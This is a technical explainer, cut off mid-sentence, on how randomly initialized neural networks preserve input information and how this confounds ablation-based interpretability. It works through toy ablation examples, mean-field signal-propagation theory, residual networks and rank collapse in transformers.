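# What Randomly Initialized Neural Networks Compute and How It Confounds Ablation-Based Interpretability

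## What random initialization, ablation and circuit claims are

A randomly initialized neural network is one that has not been trained, so its weights are still the random values it started with. It performs no useful task, but it still computes a definite function of its input, and its output preserves much of the information that distinguishes one input from another. Interpretability research tries to explain trained networks by examining their internal parts. One of its main tools is ablation, which means disabling a part of the network and measuring what changes. Explanations based on ablation are usually meant to describe something the network learned, so they can be wrong if the network already performed some of the same computation before training.

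### Networks and their starting weights

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds constants called biases, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative results with zero. The resulting numbers are called activations, and each position in the list is called a unit. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the network's errors on examples. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations vary with the input.

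Most work on circuits concerns the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) set out the vocabulary that later studies share. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, its embedding. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum to which every later part of the model adds its output. Attention heads take information from the stream at one token's position and add it to the stream at another's. MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks are small ordinary networks that work on each position separately. A final matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token. GPT-2 small, the OpenAI model whose circuits researchers have studied most, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each.

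Every part adds its output to the stream, so what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. A block that does nothing useful therefore leaves the earlier content more or less unchanged.

Before training, the software draws each weight independently from a fixed probability distribution, commonly a normal distribution with mean zero and a small standard deviation such as 0.02. Biases usually start at zero. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) built 156 untrained runs with initialization scales from 0.005 to 1 and found that the scale largely determined what happened to a document's representation as it passed through the layers. However, they randomized only the transformer blocks and kept the trained embeddings. "Untrained" often has this partial meaning, so it is worth checking which weights were randomized,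 because trained embeddings alone carry a good deal of learned information.

Re-initialization resets some of a trained network's weights to the exact random values they had before training. Re-randomization replaces those weights with newly drawn random values.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Ablating a component means overwriting its output while the network runs. Researchers differ on what to replace it with, and a three-unit network is enough to show how much the choice matters.

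Suppose a network with three units receives a number x, which is +1 for input P and −1 for input Q. The right answer is "yes" for P and "no" for Q. Unit 1 computes 5 + x, so its activation is 6 on P and 4 on Q. Unit 2 is always 5, and unit 3 computes 0.5x. The network adds units 1 and 3, subtracts unit 2, and answers "yes" if the resulting score is positive.

| Change to the network | Score on P | Score on Q | Right answers |
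|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | −1.5 | 2 of 2 |
| Unit 1 set to zero | −4.5 | −5.5 | 1 of 2 |
| Unit 1 set to its mean, 5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2 of 2 |
| Unit 1 given its value on the other input | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 of 2 |
| Unit 2 set to zero | 6.5 | 3.5 | 1 of 2 |
| Unit 2 set to its mean, or to its value on the other input | 1.5 | −1.5 | 2 of 2 |

Zero ablation shifts the score by 5 on average whether the target is unit 1 or unit 2, although unit 2 carries no information about the input. Ablating unit 2 removes an offset that the rest of the sum relied on. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) raised this objection to zero ablation in *Interpretability in the Wild*, noting that zero is an arbitrary value and that later parts of a network may depend on a component's average output as if it were a bias. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) makes the same point by splitting a head's output into a mean and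 the variation around it. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation.

Mean ablation sets unit 1 to 5, a value it never takes on any real input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) recounts the argument that zeros and means both push a model too far from activations that can actually occur. This argument favors resample ablation, which replaces a component's value with its value on another input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) formally defines that other input as an independent random draw. Under this definition, half the draws would change nothing in the toy network, and accuracy would average 50 percent. The table shows only the draws that change the unit's value.

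Li and Janson also separate two kinds of damage from ablation. It deletes what the component conveyed about the input, and it may insert false information in its place, which they call spoofing. To estimate how much each contributes, they searched for the constant replacement that hurts the model least. On a standard task in GPT-2 small, for the median component, this constant did 11.1 percent as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0 percent as much as mean ablation and 17.7 percent as much as resampling. The best constant conveys no more about the input than the other three replacements do, so most of the damage those methods measure on this task comes from the replacement disturbing the model, not from lost information.

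### Circuits, necessity and sufficiency

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that a researcher claims carries out a particular behavior. The best-known example comes from Wang and colleagues. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small assigns a higher probability to "Mary" than to "John", and it ranks the correct name higher in 99.3 percent of such sentences. Wang and colleagues attributed most of this behavior to 26 attention heads. To run the circuit by itself, they mean-ablated every head outside it, taking the means over sentences with three unrelated names to preserve the grammar while removing the clue to the answer.

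Faithfulness is how closely the circuit, run in this way, reproduces the full network. For the name task, the usual measure is the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names in the ablated model, as a percentage of the same gap in the intact model. Some papers use a distance instead, for which lower is better. The score depends on both the circuit and the ablation method. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method, and that small changes in method often changed the scores considerably.

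Saying that a circuit is responsible for a behavior can mean that the circuit is sufficient for the behavior or that it is necessary. A circuit is sufficient if it produces the behavior when everything else is ablated, and necessary if the behavior fails when the circuit is ablated. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use logic gates to show that neither property implies the other. When an output requires both A and B, each is necessary but not sufficient, and when either one is enough, each is sufficient but not necessary.

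Most of the problems arise in the "or" case, where either of two components is enough. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), two internal nodes A and B each copy a binary input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The network gives the correct output with A alone, B alone, or both, so three circuits tie at perfect faithfulness, and preferring smaller circuits still leaves two. Ablating A changes nothing, because B still produces the correct output. This is called overdetermination, meaning that several pathways are each sufficient. Forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 does flip the output, so a richer set of interventions can expose the second pathway, at least when the experimenter knows where to look. Large models contain approximate versions of this gate. Wang and colleagues found backup heads that take over the copying of names only after the regular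 heads are ablated, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which such backups restored about 70 percent of the lost effect.

A claim of necessity also needs a comparison, since removing any sizable piece of a network does some harm. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) takes the accuracy lost by ablating the circuit, subtracts the accuracy lost by ablating a random set with the same number and type of components, and divides the difference by the intact model's accuracy. Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were necessary by this measure on most of the paper's six tasks. Yet with one of the two discovery methods, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks, so the components were necessary for nearly every task. Size-matched comparisons remain standard. In *A Circuit for In-Context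 Learning* (2026), keeping a random set of heads was almost as bad as keeping none, while the proposed circuit retained a good part of the model's margin. These random sets come from inside a trained network, so they test whether the researcher picked the right components, not whether the method would have found an equally good circuit in a network with random weights.

### Information that is present, readable or used

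The claim that information "survives" in a randomized network can mean that the information is present in the activations, that a simple decoder can read it out, or that the rest of the network uses it. Each of these requires different evidence.

If a network maps different sentences to different activations, the activations determine the sentence and therefore every property of it. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) concludes from this that a language model's representations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the raw text does. The argument doesn't depend on training, so it applies equally to a random layer that keeps distinct inputs distinct.

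Readability is a stronger property. The usual test is a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to predict the property from the activations. Suppose two activations are each 0 or 1 and the property is whether they differ. The two activations determine the property, but a linear probe, which thresholds a weighted sum of them, gets at most three of the four cases right. If we add a third activation equal to the product of the first two, the property equals the first plus the second minus twice the third, so a linear probe can predict it perfectly. The third activation adds no information but makes the existing information accessible to the probe. A few random nonlinear units will usually have the same effect, which is one reason probes can succeed on networks that have learned nothing. *Conditional probing* (2021) accordingly treats accessibility beyond some baseline as what probing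 should measure.

A probe can decode information from a network's internal state even if the network doesn't use that information to choose its answer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a minimal example. An internal state equals the correct label Z, which is 0 or 1, and the network computes a score of 0 for the first answer and Z − 2 for the second. The second score is −2 or −1, so the network always gives the first answer, even though a probe on the state recovers the label every time. The label still affects the second score here, but setting the state's outgoing weight to zero would remove that effect too.

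Trained models show the same split. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), probes could read the nesting depth, the distance between brackets and the identity of the most recent unclosed bracket from models that process nested brackets. Removing the directions that encoded depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, whereas blocking attention to the unclosed bracket destroyed it. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found middle-layer activations in object-counting image models that changed the model's answer when swapped, even though probes recovered little about the count from them.

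### How surviving structure misleads

The most obvious error is false discovery, in which a method finds structure in a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, named after a brain-scanning experiment on a dead fish, lists reports of this for maps of important input features, probes, sparse autoencoders (which break each activation into a few directions), circuit searches and tests that match networks to algorithms. In the paper's own demonstration, a probe predicted the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews with some success, using activations from a randomly initialized BERT, a language model from Google. The activations may well carry information about sentiment, since word choice differs between good and bad reviews and random layers preserve some of that difference. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned to represent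 sentiment.

A subtler error is to credit training with all of a trained network's above-chance score. An untrained network of the same architecture may also score above chance, and training accounts only for the difference between the two scores. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports both scores for a method that looks for meaningful features in single activations, where guessing gives 0.5. Three trained models scored 0.801, 0.763 and 0.844, while random versions of the same models scored 0.608, 0.603 and 0.679. The random versions therefore achieved between 36 and 52 percent of the trained models' gain over chance. The paper attributes this to similarities between token embeddings passing through random projections. Training added the rest, although this result comes from a single random seed.

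The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. The Dead Salmons paper also compared sentiment probes on the trained BERT with probes on 100 random versions of it. Probes on every trained layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random versions. The later layers did trend upward. For parts of speech, only the middle layers stayed above the random baseline. The other layers still contain part-of-speech information, much of which was already in the token embeddings.

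The third error is specific to experiments that randomize a component to remove it. A randomized component still passes signal. In Pythia-160m, a small open language model, probes on the embeddings of place names predicted about 45 percent of the variation in latitude and longitude. Probes on the output of a full stack of randomized transformer blocks, with the trained embeddings left in place, still predicted about 38 percent.

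Suppose we ablate unit 1 of the three-unit network by redrawing its weights, and it now computes −0.8x, giving −0.8 on P and 0.8 on Q. The scores become −5.3 and −4.7, so the network answers "no" to both inputs and gets one right, the same number as under zero ablation. But unit 1 still separates P from Q perfectly, so a probe could use its output to tell them apart, as could any later layer that was able to adapt. If a behavior persists after an experimenter randomizes a component, the experimenter therefore cannot conclude that the behavior doesn't depend on that component, because the random version may be carrying the signal. If the behavior fails, the cause may be the loss of what the component had learned, or the random output may have disrupted the computation downstream.

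## What mean-field theory says a deep random network preserves

Whether an untrained network still distinguishes its inputs after many layers depends largely on the size of its random weights and biases. Mean-field theory makes this precise in the limit of infinitely wide layers, where random differences between units average out. Two numbers are then enough to describe what a layer does, the size of the signal that one input produces and the similarity of the signals that two inputs produce. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) derived the rules for how both numbers change from layer to layer in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*.

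### The length map and the correlation map

The standard setting is a fully connected network, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. Each unit adds its bias to a weighted sum of these inputs to get its pre-activation, then applies a nonlinear function φ to get its activation. With N units per layer, the weights and biases have mean zero, with variance σ_w²/N for the weights and σ_b² for the biases. Dividing the weight variance by N keeps the weighted sum about the same size whatever the layer's width.

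Let q be the average squared pre-activation in a layer, which measures the length of the signal there. A unit with pre-activation h adds an independent random term with variance φ(h)²σ_w²/N to each pre-activation in the next layer. Independent variances add up, so the total is σ_w² times the average of φ(h)² over the layer, plus σ_b² for the bias. In a wide layer the pre-activations follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance q. We can therefore replace the average over units with an expected value, written E, over a standard normal variable z:

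q_new = σ_w² · E[φ(√q · z)²] + σ_b²

This is the length map. A second input passes through the same weights and biases, and the same argument gives the average product p of the two inputs' pre-activations:

p_new = σ_w² · E[φ(u) · φ(v)] + σ_b²

Here u and v are normal variables with variance q and correlation c. When both signals have the same length, c equals p/q, the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The correlation after the layer is p_new/q_new, and the function from the old c to the new one is called the correlation map. Both inputs receive the same biases, so σ_b² raises p and q equally, which pushes c toward 1.

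In networks that use tanh, an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1, the length often reaches a fixed value q* within about 4 layers, whatever its starting value. Correlations typically take about 20 layers to settle, so it is reasonable to study them as if every signal already had length q*. Random networks with 1,000 units per layer closely followed both maps in simulations by Poole and colleagues.

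### The ordered phase, the chaotic phase and the edge of chaos

Two identical inputs stay identical, so the correlation map always takes 1 to 1. For two inputs that are almost identical, the outcome depends on the slope of the map at that point, which is

χ = σ_w² · E[φ′(√q* · z)²]

where φ′ is the slope of φ. Each layer multiplies a small value of 1 − c by χ. The squared distance between two signals of equal length is proportional to 1 − c, so each layer also multiplies a small squared distance by χ.

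If χ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase. The representations of different inputs grow more alike with every layer, and a deep enough network gives nearly the same output for all of them. In *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017) attribute this to the shared biases, which eventually outweigh the differences between inputs.

If χ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase, and nearby inputs move apart. In tanh networks, the correlation settles at a value below 1 that is the same for every pair of different inputs. Two photographs of the same cat would end up no more alike than a photograph of the cat and one of a truck. The signals still differ, so in principle they determine the input, but the distances between them no longer reflect which inputs were similar, so a probe fitted to some of these signals would have little basis for classifying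 new ones.

The edge of chaos is the boundary where χ equals 1. For tanh, it is a curve of weight and bias variances. Bukva, de Gier and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* that a weight variance of 2.00 with a bias variance of 0.104 lies on this curve. Even on the edge, inputs slowly become more alike, because χ describes only very small differences between them. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019) proved in *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training* that for smooth functions such as tanh, 1 − c eventually falls in proportion to 1/depth, far more slowly than the exponential fall in the ordered phase.

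### How many layers a difference survives

*Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) introduced depth scales, derived from these slopes, to measure how far a signal travels. After l layers, the gap between the length and its final value shrinks roughly as e^(−l/ξ_q), and the gap between the correlation and its final value as e^(−l/ξ_c). Here ξ_c is −1/ln(s), where s is the slope of the correlation map at the final correlation. In the ordered phase, s equals χ. For tanh, ξ_q stays short at every setting, so the network soon loses information about an input's overall magnitude, but ξ_c grows without limit as the settings approach the edge of chaos.

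If χ is 0.9, the depth scale is −1/ln(0.9), or about 9.5 layers. After 50 layers, 0.9⁵⁰ or about 0.5 percent of a small difference remains, measured by 1 − c. The distance is proportional to the square root of 1 − c, so about 7 percent of it remains. If χ is 0.99, the depth scale is about 99 layers, and about 60 percent of 1 − c remains after 50 layers. A modest change in the initial weights can determine whether a 50-layer random network preserves most of a difference or almost none of it.

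Schoenholz and colleagues expected that a network could learn only if differences between inputs reached its output. To test this, they trained networks of 10 to 300 layers, with weight variances from 1 to 4 and a bias variance of 0.05, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs in ten classes). Networks trained successfully up to a depth of about 6ξ_c, where e^(−6), or about 0.25 percent, of a difference remains. For χ = 0.9, this limit would be about 57 layers. The limit did not visibly depend on the dataset, the training time or the optimizer. They had no explanation for the factor of six.

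The slope χ also governs gradients, which training sends backward through the network to adjust each weight. They vanish with depth in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic phase. Hayou and colleagues trained networks with 200 layers of 300 units on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Networks that started in the ordered phase stayed at about 10 percent accuracy on both tasks, which is chance. Those that started on the edge of chaos reached between 94 and 98 percent on MNIST and between 37 and 46 percent on CIFAR-10, depending on φ.

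Starting on the edge does not guarantee good training. In 100-layer tanh networks with typical learning rates, Bukva and colleagues found that accuracy dropped once the weight variance along the edge exceeded about 2.5. They attribute this to pre-activations large enough to fall on the flat parts of tanh, where gradients are close to zero.

Engineers choose initial weights that let a network train, and in deep networks those weights carry differences between inputs all the way to the output. The untrained version of a successful deep network is therefore likely to preserve a good deal of information about its inputs. Interpretability researchers who use it as a null model, a baseline that lacks the mechanism under study, should expect it to score above chance.

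### A worked example with ReLU

ReLU is the function that replaces negative values with zero. For ReLU networks the edge of chaos is a single setting, a weight variance of 2 with no biases. ReLU removes half of the average squared pre-activation and the weight variance of 2 restores it, so the length stays the same from layer to layer. The correlation map has an exact formula:

c_new = [√(1 − c²) + c · (π − arccos c)] / π

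Two inputs at right angles have a correlation of 0, and the formula maps this to 1/π, or about 0.318. The correlation increases because ReLU outputs are never negative. Inputs at right angles give each unit two independent pre-activations. If these have variance 1, the average ReLU output is 1/√(2π) for each input, so the average product is 1/(2π). Dividing this by the average squared output, which is 1/2, gives 1/π.

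Suppose input X has a correlation of 0.5 with input A and 0 with input B. Applying the formula three times gives these values:

| Random layers | Correlation of X and A | Correlation of X and B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.609 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| 2 | 0.684 | 0.494 | 0.190 |
| 3 | 0.738 | 0.605 | 0.133 |

All the inputs grow more alike with depth, but X remains closer to A than to B. The slope of the map is arcsin(c)/π + 1/2, which is positive for every c above −1, so the more similar of two pairs stays more similar at any depth. The slope is also below 1 until c reaches 1, so the differences in similarity keep shrinking.

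At large depth l, 1 − c falls as 9π²/(2l²), or about 44/l², so doubling the depth cuts it to a quarter. At the edge of chaos, ReLU networks lose distinctions between inputs faster than tanh networks because ReLU has a kink at zero (Fernandez Sarmiento, 2026, *Dropout Universality*). Two nearly identical pre-activations can fall on opposite sides of zero, and ReLU then passes one and sets the other to zero, which removes part of the difference between them.

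Without biases, the weight variance has no effect on these correlations, because halving every weight in a ReLU layer halves its outputs and leaves the angles between output vectors unchanged. In a plain ReLU network with 768 units per layer, the common standard deviation of 0.02 gives a weight variance σ_w² of 768 × 0.0004, or about 0.31. Each layer would shrink q to about 15 percent of its previous value, but the correlations would follow the same sequence as in the table. After a few layers the signal would be so small that a method based on magnitudes could miss it, though a probe that rescales its inputs could still use it.

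### Random layers as a fixed similarity function

Two random draws of a wide layer produce different activations but nearly the same similarity between any two inputs. In this sense, the layer computes a fixed similarity function, called a kernel, that depends only on φ and the two variances. For ReLU, it is the arc-cosine kernel. *Invariance of Weight Distributions in Rectified MLPs* (2017) normalizes this kernel to give the cosine similarity between hidden signals, which is the quantity in the table above, and plots the resulting curve alongside samples from a random layer with 1,000 units.

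The same kernel appears when we look at one output unit across many random networks. As the layers become wider, the unit's outputs on any finite set of inputs approach a joint normal distribution, and the length and correlation maps give its variances and covariances. A random function with jointly normal values is called a Gaussian process. In the 1990s, Radford Neal showed this limit for networks with one hidden layer. Lee and colleagues extended the result to deep networks, as did *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland and colleagues, 2018), which proved it under broad conditions. *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes* (2020) calls the kernel the "random features kernel" and lists "conjugate kernel" and "NNGP kernel" as alternative names.

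Suppose we freeze the random layers and train only a linear readout, a final layer that takes weighted sums of their activations. With a standard loss this is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. Daniely, Frostig and Singer (2016), in *Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks*, proved that with enough random units, such a readout can approximate every function in a large family associated with the kernel.

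In the ReLU example, let A have the label +1 and B the label −1, with A and B at right angles, and let X be a new input to classify. Kernel regression predicts X's label from its similarity to A and B, corrected for their similarity to each other. Here the prediction is the gap in the table divided by 1 minus the correlation of A and B. This gives 0.5/1, or 0.5, on the raw inputs and 0.133/0.395, or about 0.34, after three random layers. Both predictions are positive, so both assign X to A's class. The layers move the correlations close together, but the regression divides the remaining gap by a smaller number, which recovers much of the original score.

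Lee and colleagues applied this kind of prediction to real images, using kernels for infinitely wide random networks. They compared the results with those of fully connected networks trained in the usual way. For both methods, they chose the depth and variances by validation accuracy. The table gives the test accuracy of the ReLU versions.

| Task and number of training images | Trained network | Random-network kernel |
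|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,000 | 92.5% | 92.8% |
| MNIST, 10,000 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| MNIST, 50,000 | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 32.3% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 | 45.5% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 45,000 | 53.1% | 55.7% |

The kernels matched or beat the trained networks although they contain no learned features. Some of the best kernels were deep, including the one for 1,000 MNIST images, which corresponds to a random network with 20 layers. Accuracy was best near the edge of chaos. Away from it, the kernel became flatter with depth until the remaining differences were too small for the computer's numerical precision to represent, and accuracy fell toward chance.

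The comparison shows that a high readout score alone is poor evidence of feature learning. These experiments used the labels only in the final regression, and everything before it came from the architecture and the initial variances. The tasks are small and fully connected networks are a weak choice for photographs, so the comparison does not show that feature learning is useless in general.

### Corrections for finite width

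In a finite layer of N units, the average over units differs from its expected value by a relative amount of order 1/√N, and these deviations build up over many layers. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, calculated how they affect the distance between two nearby inputs. Each layer multiplies the squared distance by a random factor, so the logarithm of the squared distance changes by a random amount. The average change is ln χ + a/N, where a is negative and depends on φ and the initial variances.

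A simple case shows why a is negative. If each layer multiplies the squared distance by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, the average over many networks stays constant. In a typical network, though, the two factors occur about equally often, and each pair multiplies the squared distance by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so it shrinks with depth. The average stays constant because a few networks have unusually many factors of 1.1.

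A typical finite network on the infinite-width edge of chaos is therefore slightly in the ordered phase. For tanh with a bias variance of 0.05, a is −1.68, so in a network with 64 units per layer, the typical squared distance shrinks by a factor of about 14 over 100 layers. Preserving the distance requires increasing the weight variance by about 8/N, which is 0.12 at width 64. The shift measured in simulations is 0.14. Caesar also attributes an earlier disagreement to the difference between average and typical networks. Calculations that averaged over many networks had found no shift in the edge at this order, whereas simulations of individual networks had found one.

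The distinction matters for random baselines because a researcher who randomizes a model once will usually get a typical network, not the average one. About two fifths of the variance in the logarithm of the squared distance comes from an offset shared by all pairs of inputs in the same network. Testing more inputs on one random network doesn't remove this offset, so a reliable baseline needs several random networks.

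Caesar also estimated how much information about the original similarity of two inputs survives in tanh networks on the edge of chaos. For weak enough signals, the estimate is about ½ · log₂(1 + 1.2N/L) bits per pair for L layers of N units, so it depends only on the ratio of width to depth. With 40 layers, this gives 0.8 bits at width 64 and 2.0 bits at width 512. ReLU networks kept fewer bits, by a factor of 1.3 to 4.6. The estimate comes from sending many pairs of inputs through the same network and treats the scatter among those pairs as normally distributed noise, so these figures are approximations, not strict limits.

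Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, calculated how the angle between two inputs changes across the layers of a ReLU network of finite width N. In the infinite-width theory, the angle eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/depth. Finite width also shrinks it exponentially, by a factor of roughly e^(−l/N) after l layers. This exponential shrinkage becomes the larger effect when the angle falls below about 3π/N radians (about 2 degrees at width 256), by which point the depth is comparable to the width. Their formula closely matched the spread of angles across 5,000 simulated networks of width 256.

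The corrections are small for wide, shallow networks. With 12 fully connected layers of 768 units, the extra factor reduces the angle by less than 2 percent. The infinite-width maps therefore describe wide, shallow random networks well, provided they are fully connected.

### What the theory does not cover

The derivation assumes that the weights are independent of one another and of the activations they multiply. Training breaks both assumptions, so the maps don't describe a trained layer. They can describe a re-randomized layer inside a trained network, because its fresh weights are independent of the activations that reach it. They may not describe a re-initialized layer, which is reset to its original initial weights. Training started with those weights in place, so the activations that reach the layer may depend on them.

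The theory also reduces the data to the inputs' lengths and pairwise similarities. For a fully connected random layer this loses little, since rearranging the pixels of every image in the same way would not change the similarities. Other architectures are more sensitive to the kind of data. A 2022 study by Nachum and colleagues, cited by Jakub and Nica, found that how quickly random convolutional networks lose distinctions between inputs depends on the type of input.

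Structure in the data can also make more of the input recoverable. *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights* (Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein, 2015) proves that inputs can be approximately reconstructed from the output of a single random layer if the data vary in only a few independent ways, even when each input consists of many numbers. The error bound shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the layer's width, so quadrupling the width halves the bound. The required width depends mainly on the number of independent ways the data vary, and much less on the number of values in each input.

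Giryes and colleagues point out that random networks don't use labels. A random layer helps with a task only to the extent that inputs with the same label already resemble each other. Two film reviews that differ only in the word "not" express opposite opinions but start out very similar. A random network on the edge of chaos keeps them similar, while training can separate them.

The maps describe which differences between inputs reach a layer, but not whether later layers use them. If an experimenter re-randomizes an earlier layer, the similarities between inputs may survive almost intact, but the new weights produce a different pattern of activity across the units, which no longer matches the later layers' weights. Predicting what happens in a language model also requires accounting for skip connections and attention, which change how signals travel between layers.

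## Theory of random residual networks and transformers

A skip connection adds a block's input to its output, so the block modifies the signal instead of replacing it. Transformers have skip connections around every attention layer and MLP block, and these connections create the residual stream. They let a random transformer preserve its input through more layers than a plain random network of the same depth. Random attention counteracts this by mixing tokens together, which makes them harder to tell apart.

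### Why skip connections slow the loss

Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, extended the length and correlation maps to fully connected networks with skip connections. In the full version of their model, each block computes

x_new = x + V · φ(Wx + b) + a

where W and V are random matrices and a and b are random biases. As in a plain network, the cosine between two inputs' signals drifts toward a fixed value that doesn't depend on the inputs. In a plain tanh network away from the edge of chaos, the gap to that value shrinks exponentially with depth. With skip connections it shrinks only as a power of the depth, and the initial variances don't have to be tuned to achieve this.

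This happens because tanh outputs lie between −1 and 1, so every block adds a vector of about the same size. The squared length of the signal therefore grows in proportion to the depth l, and block l supplies only about 1/l of it. That block closes a fraction δ/l of the remaining gap, for some constant δ. Multiplying the factors 1 − δ/l over many blocks gives a gap proportional to l^(−δ). Yang and Schoenholz calculated that δ lies between 0.36 and 0.5, so making the network ten times deeper shrinks the gap by a factor of 2.3 to 3.2. By comparison, 100 plain layers with χ = 0.9 shrink a small difference by a factor of about 38,000.

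ReLU outputs scale with their inputs, so each block increases the signal's squared length by a fixed fraction r. Without biases, a block changes the cosine from c to (c + r · f(c))/(1 + r), where f is the ReLU correlation map. This moves the cosine only r/(1 + r) as far as a plain ReLU layer would. If r is 0.04, about 26 blocks change the cosine roughly as much as one plain layer does. However, the signal's length grows exponentially, and at one setting in the paper, activations overflowed the computer's number format after about 100 layers.

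Yang and Schoenholz also trained these networks on MNIST. The growth of the gradients predicted which tanh networks performed best, and the distance between two inputs' signals predicted which ReLU networks did. The cosine did not predict the best performers in either case.

### How much of the embedding reaches the last layer

Transformers use layer normalization to rescale each token's vector to a standard length. In the pre-norm design, each block takes a normalized copy of the residual stream as input and adds its output to the unnormalized stream. The block's output therefore stays about the same size even as the stream grows.

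Suppose the embedding has length 1 and each of 24 random blocks adds an independent random vector of length 0.2. Independent random vectors with hundreds of components are nearly at right angles, so their squared lengths add, and the final stream's squared length is about 1 + 24 × 0.04, or 1.96. The added vectors contribute almost nothing in the embedding's direction, so the inner product of the final stream with the embedding is still about 1. The cosine similarity between the two is therefore about 1/√1.96, or 0.71. With 768 components, chance overlaps typically shift this by only about 0.01.

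The cosine depends strongly on the size of the blocks' outputs. It would be 0.97 if each added vector had 0.05 times the embedding's norm, and 0.20 if each had the same norm as the embedding. This fits the strong effect of initialization scale that Song and colleagues found in untrained models.

The older post-norm design normalizes the stream after each addition. If every block adds a vector 0.2 times as long as the current stream, each block divides the embedding's share of the squared length by 1.04. After 24 blocks, the cosine between the stream and the embedding is 0.62, not much lower than in the pre-norm case. After 240 blocks, it is about 0.01, compared with 0.31 for pre-norm.

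Each block is a fixed function, so it makes similar additions to similar inputs rather than adding noise. In the ReLU example, input X starts with a correlation of 0.5 with input A and 0 with input B. If the 24 blocks are random ReLU networks, these correlations become about 0.57 and 0.18. The gap is still 0.38, whereas three plain ReLU layers reduced it to 0.13.

### Random attention averages tokens

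An attention head compares a query vector from one token with key vectors from the tokens it can attend to, giving each a score. The softmax function converts these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors. With normalized 768-component tokens and query and key matrices whose entries are initialized with a standard deviation of 0.02, the scores have a standard deviation of only about 0.31. A score one standard deviation above average therefore raises a token's weight by a factor of 1.4, so the head's output is close to an unweighted average.

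Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, calculated that attention over T unrelated tokens stays spread out as long as the standard deviation of the attention scores is below √(2 ln T), which is about 3.7 for 1,024 tokens. Above this value, each head concentrates on a few tokens that its random weights favor. The threshold is exact for infinitely long sequences, but at realistic lengths attention starts to concentrate at about half this value.

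In a network made only of attention layers, repeated averaging drives all the tokens toward the same vector. Researchers call this rank collapse, because a matrix whose rows are all the same has rank one. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved how fast it happens. Let R measure how far the token vectors are from being identical. One layer gives

R_new ≤ K · R³, with K = 4βH/√d

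where H is the number of heads, d is the length of the query and key vectors, and β is an upper limit on the size of the weights. Applying this L times gives

R_L ≤ K^((3^L − 1)/2) · R_0^(3^L)

If K is 1 and R starts at 0.5, the bound falls to 0.125, 0.002 and 0.000000007 after one, two and three layers. The exponent on R grows exponentially with depth, so the convergence is doubly exponential. The bound cubes R because differences between tokens enter the calculation three times. Two of these are in the scores, through the query and the key, so as tokens become alike, the scores even out and the averaging becomes more uniform. The third is in the vectors being averaged, which also differ less.

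The bound guarantees collapse only when K and the initial differences are small enough, but it doesn't require random weights. Dong and colleagues removed the skip connections from BERT and two related models, ALBERT and XLNet, and all three collapsed rapidly both before and after training.

### What holds off rank collapse

Dong and colleagues described a transformer as a sum over paths, where each path either passes through a head or skips the layer at each step. The path that skips every layer carries the embeddings to the end unchanged, which is why skip connections counteract collapse so strongly. However, Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022) showed in *Signal Propagation in Transformers* that skip connections do not prevent collapse at unlimited depth.

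A simple model shows why. Split each token's vector into a part that all tokens in the sequence share and an individual part. Uniform attention adds the same vector to every token, so it leaves the individual parts alone. Let s be the squared length of the added vector relative to that of the shared part. The vector has a random direction, so the shared part's squared length grows by a factor of 1 + s. If ρ is the average cosine between tokens, the ratio ρ/(1 − ρ) also grows by a factor of 1 + s per layer. Starting from ρ = 0.1, this gives:

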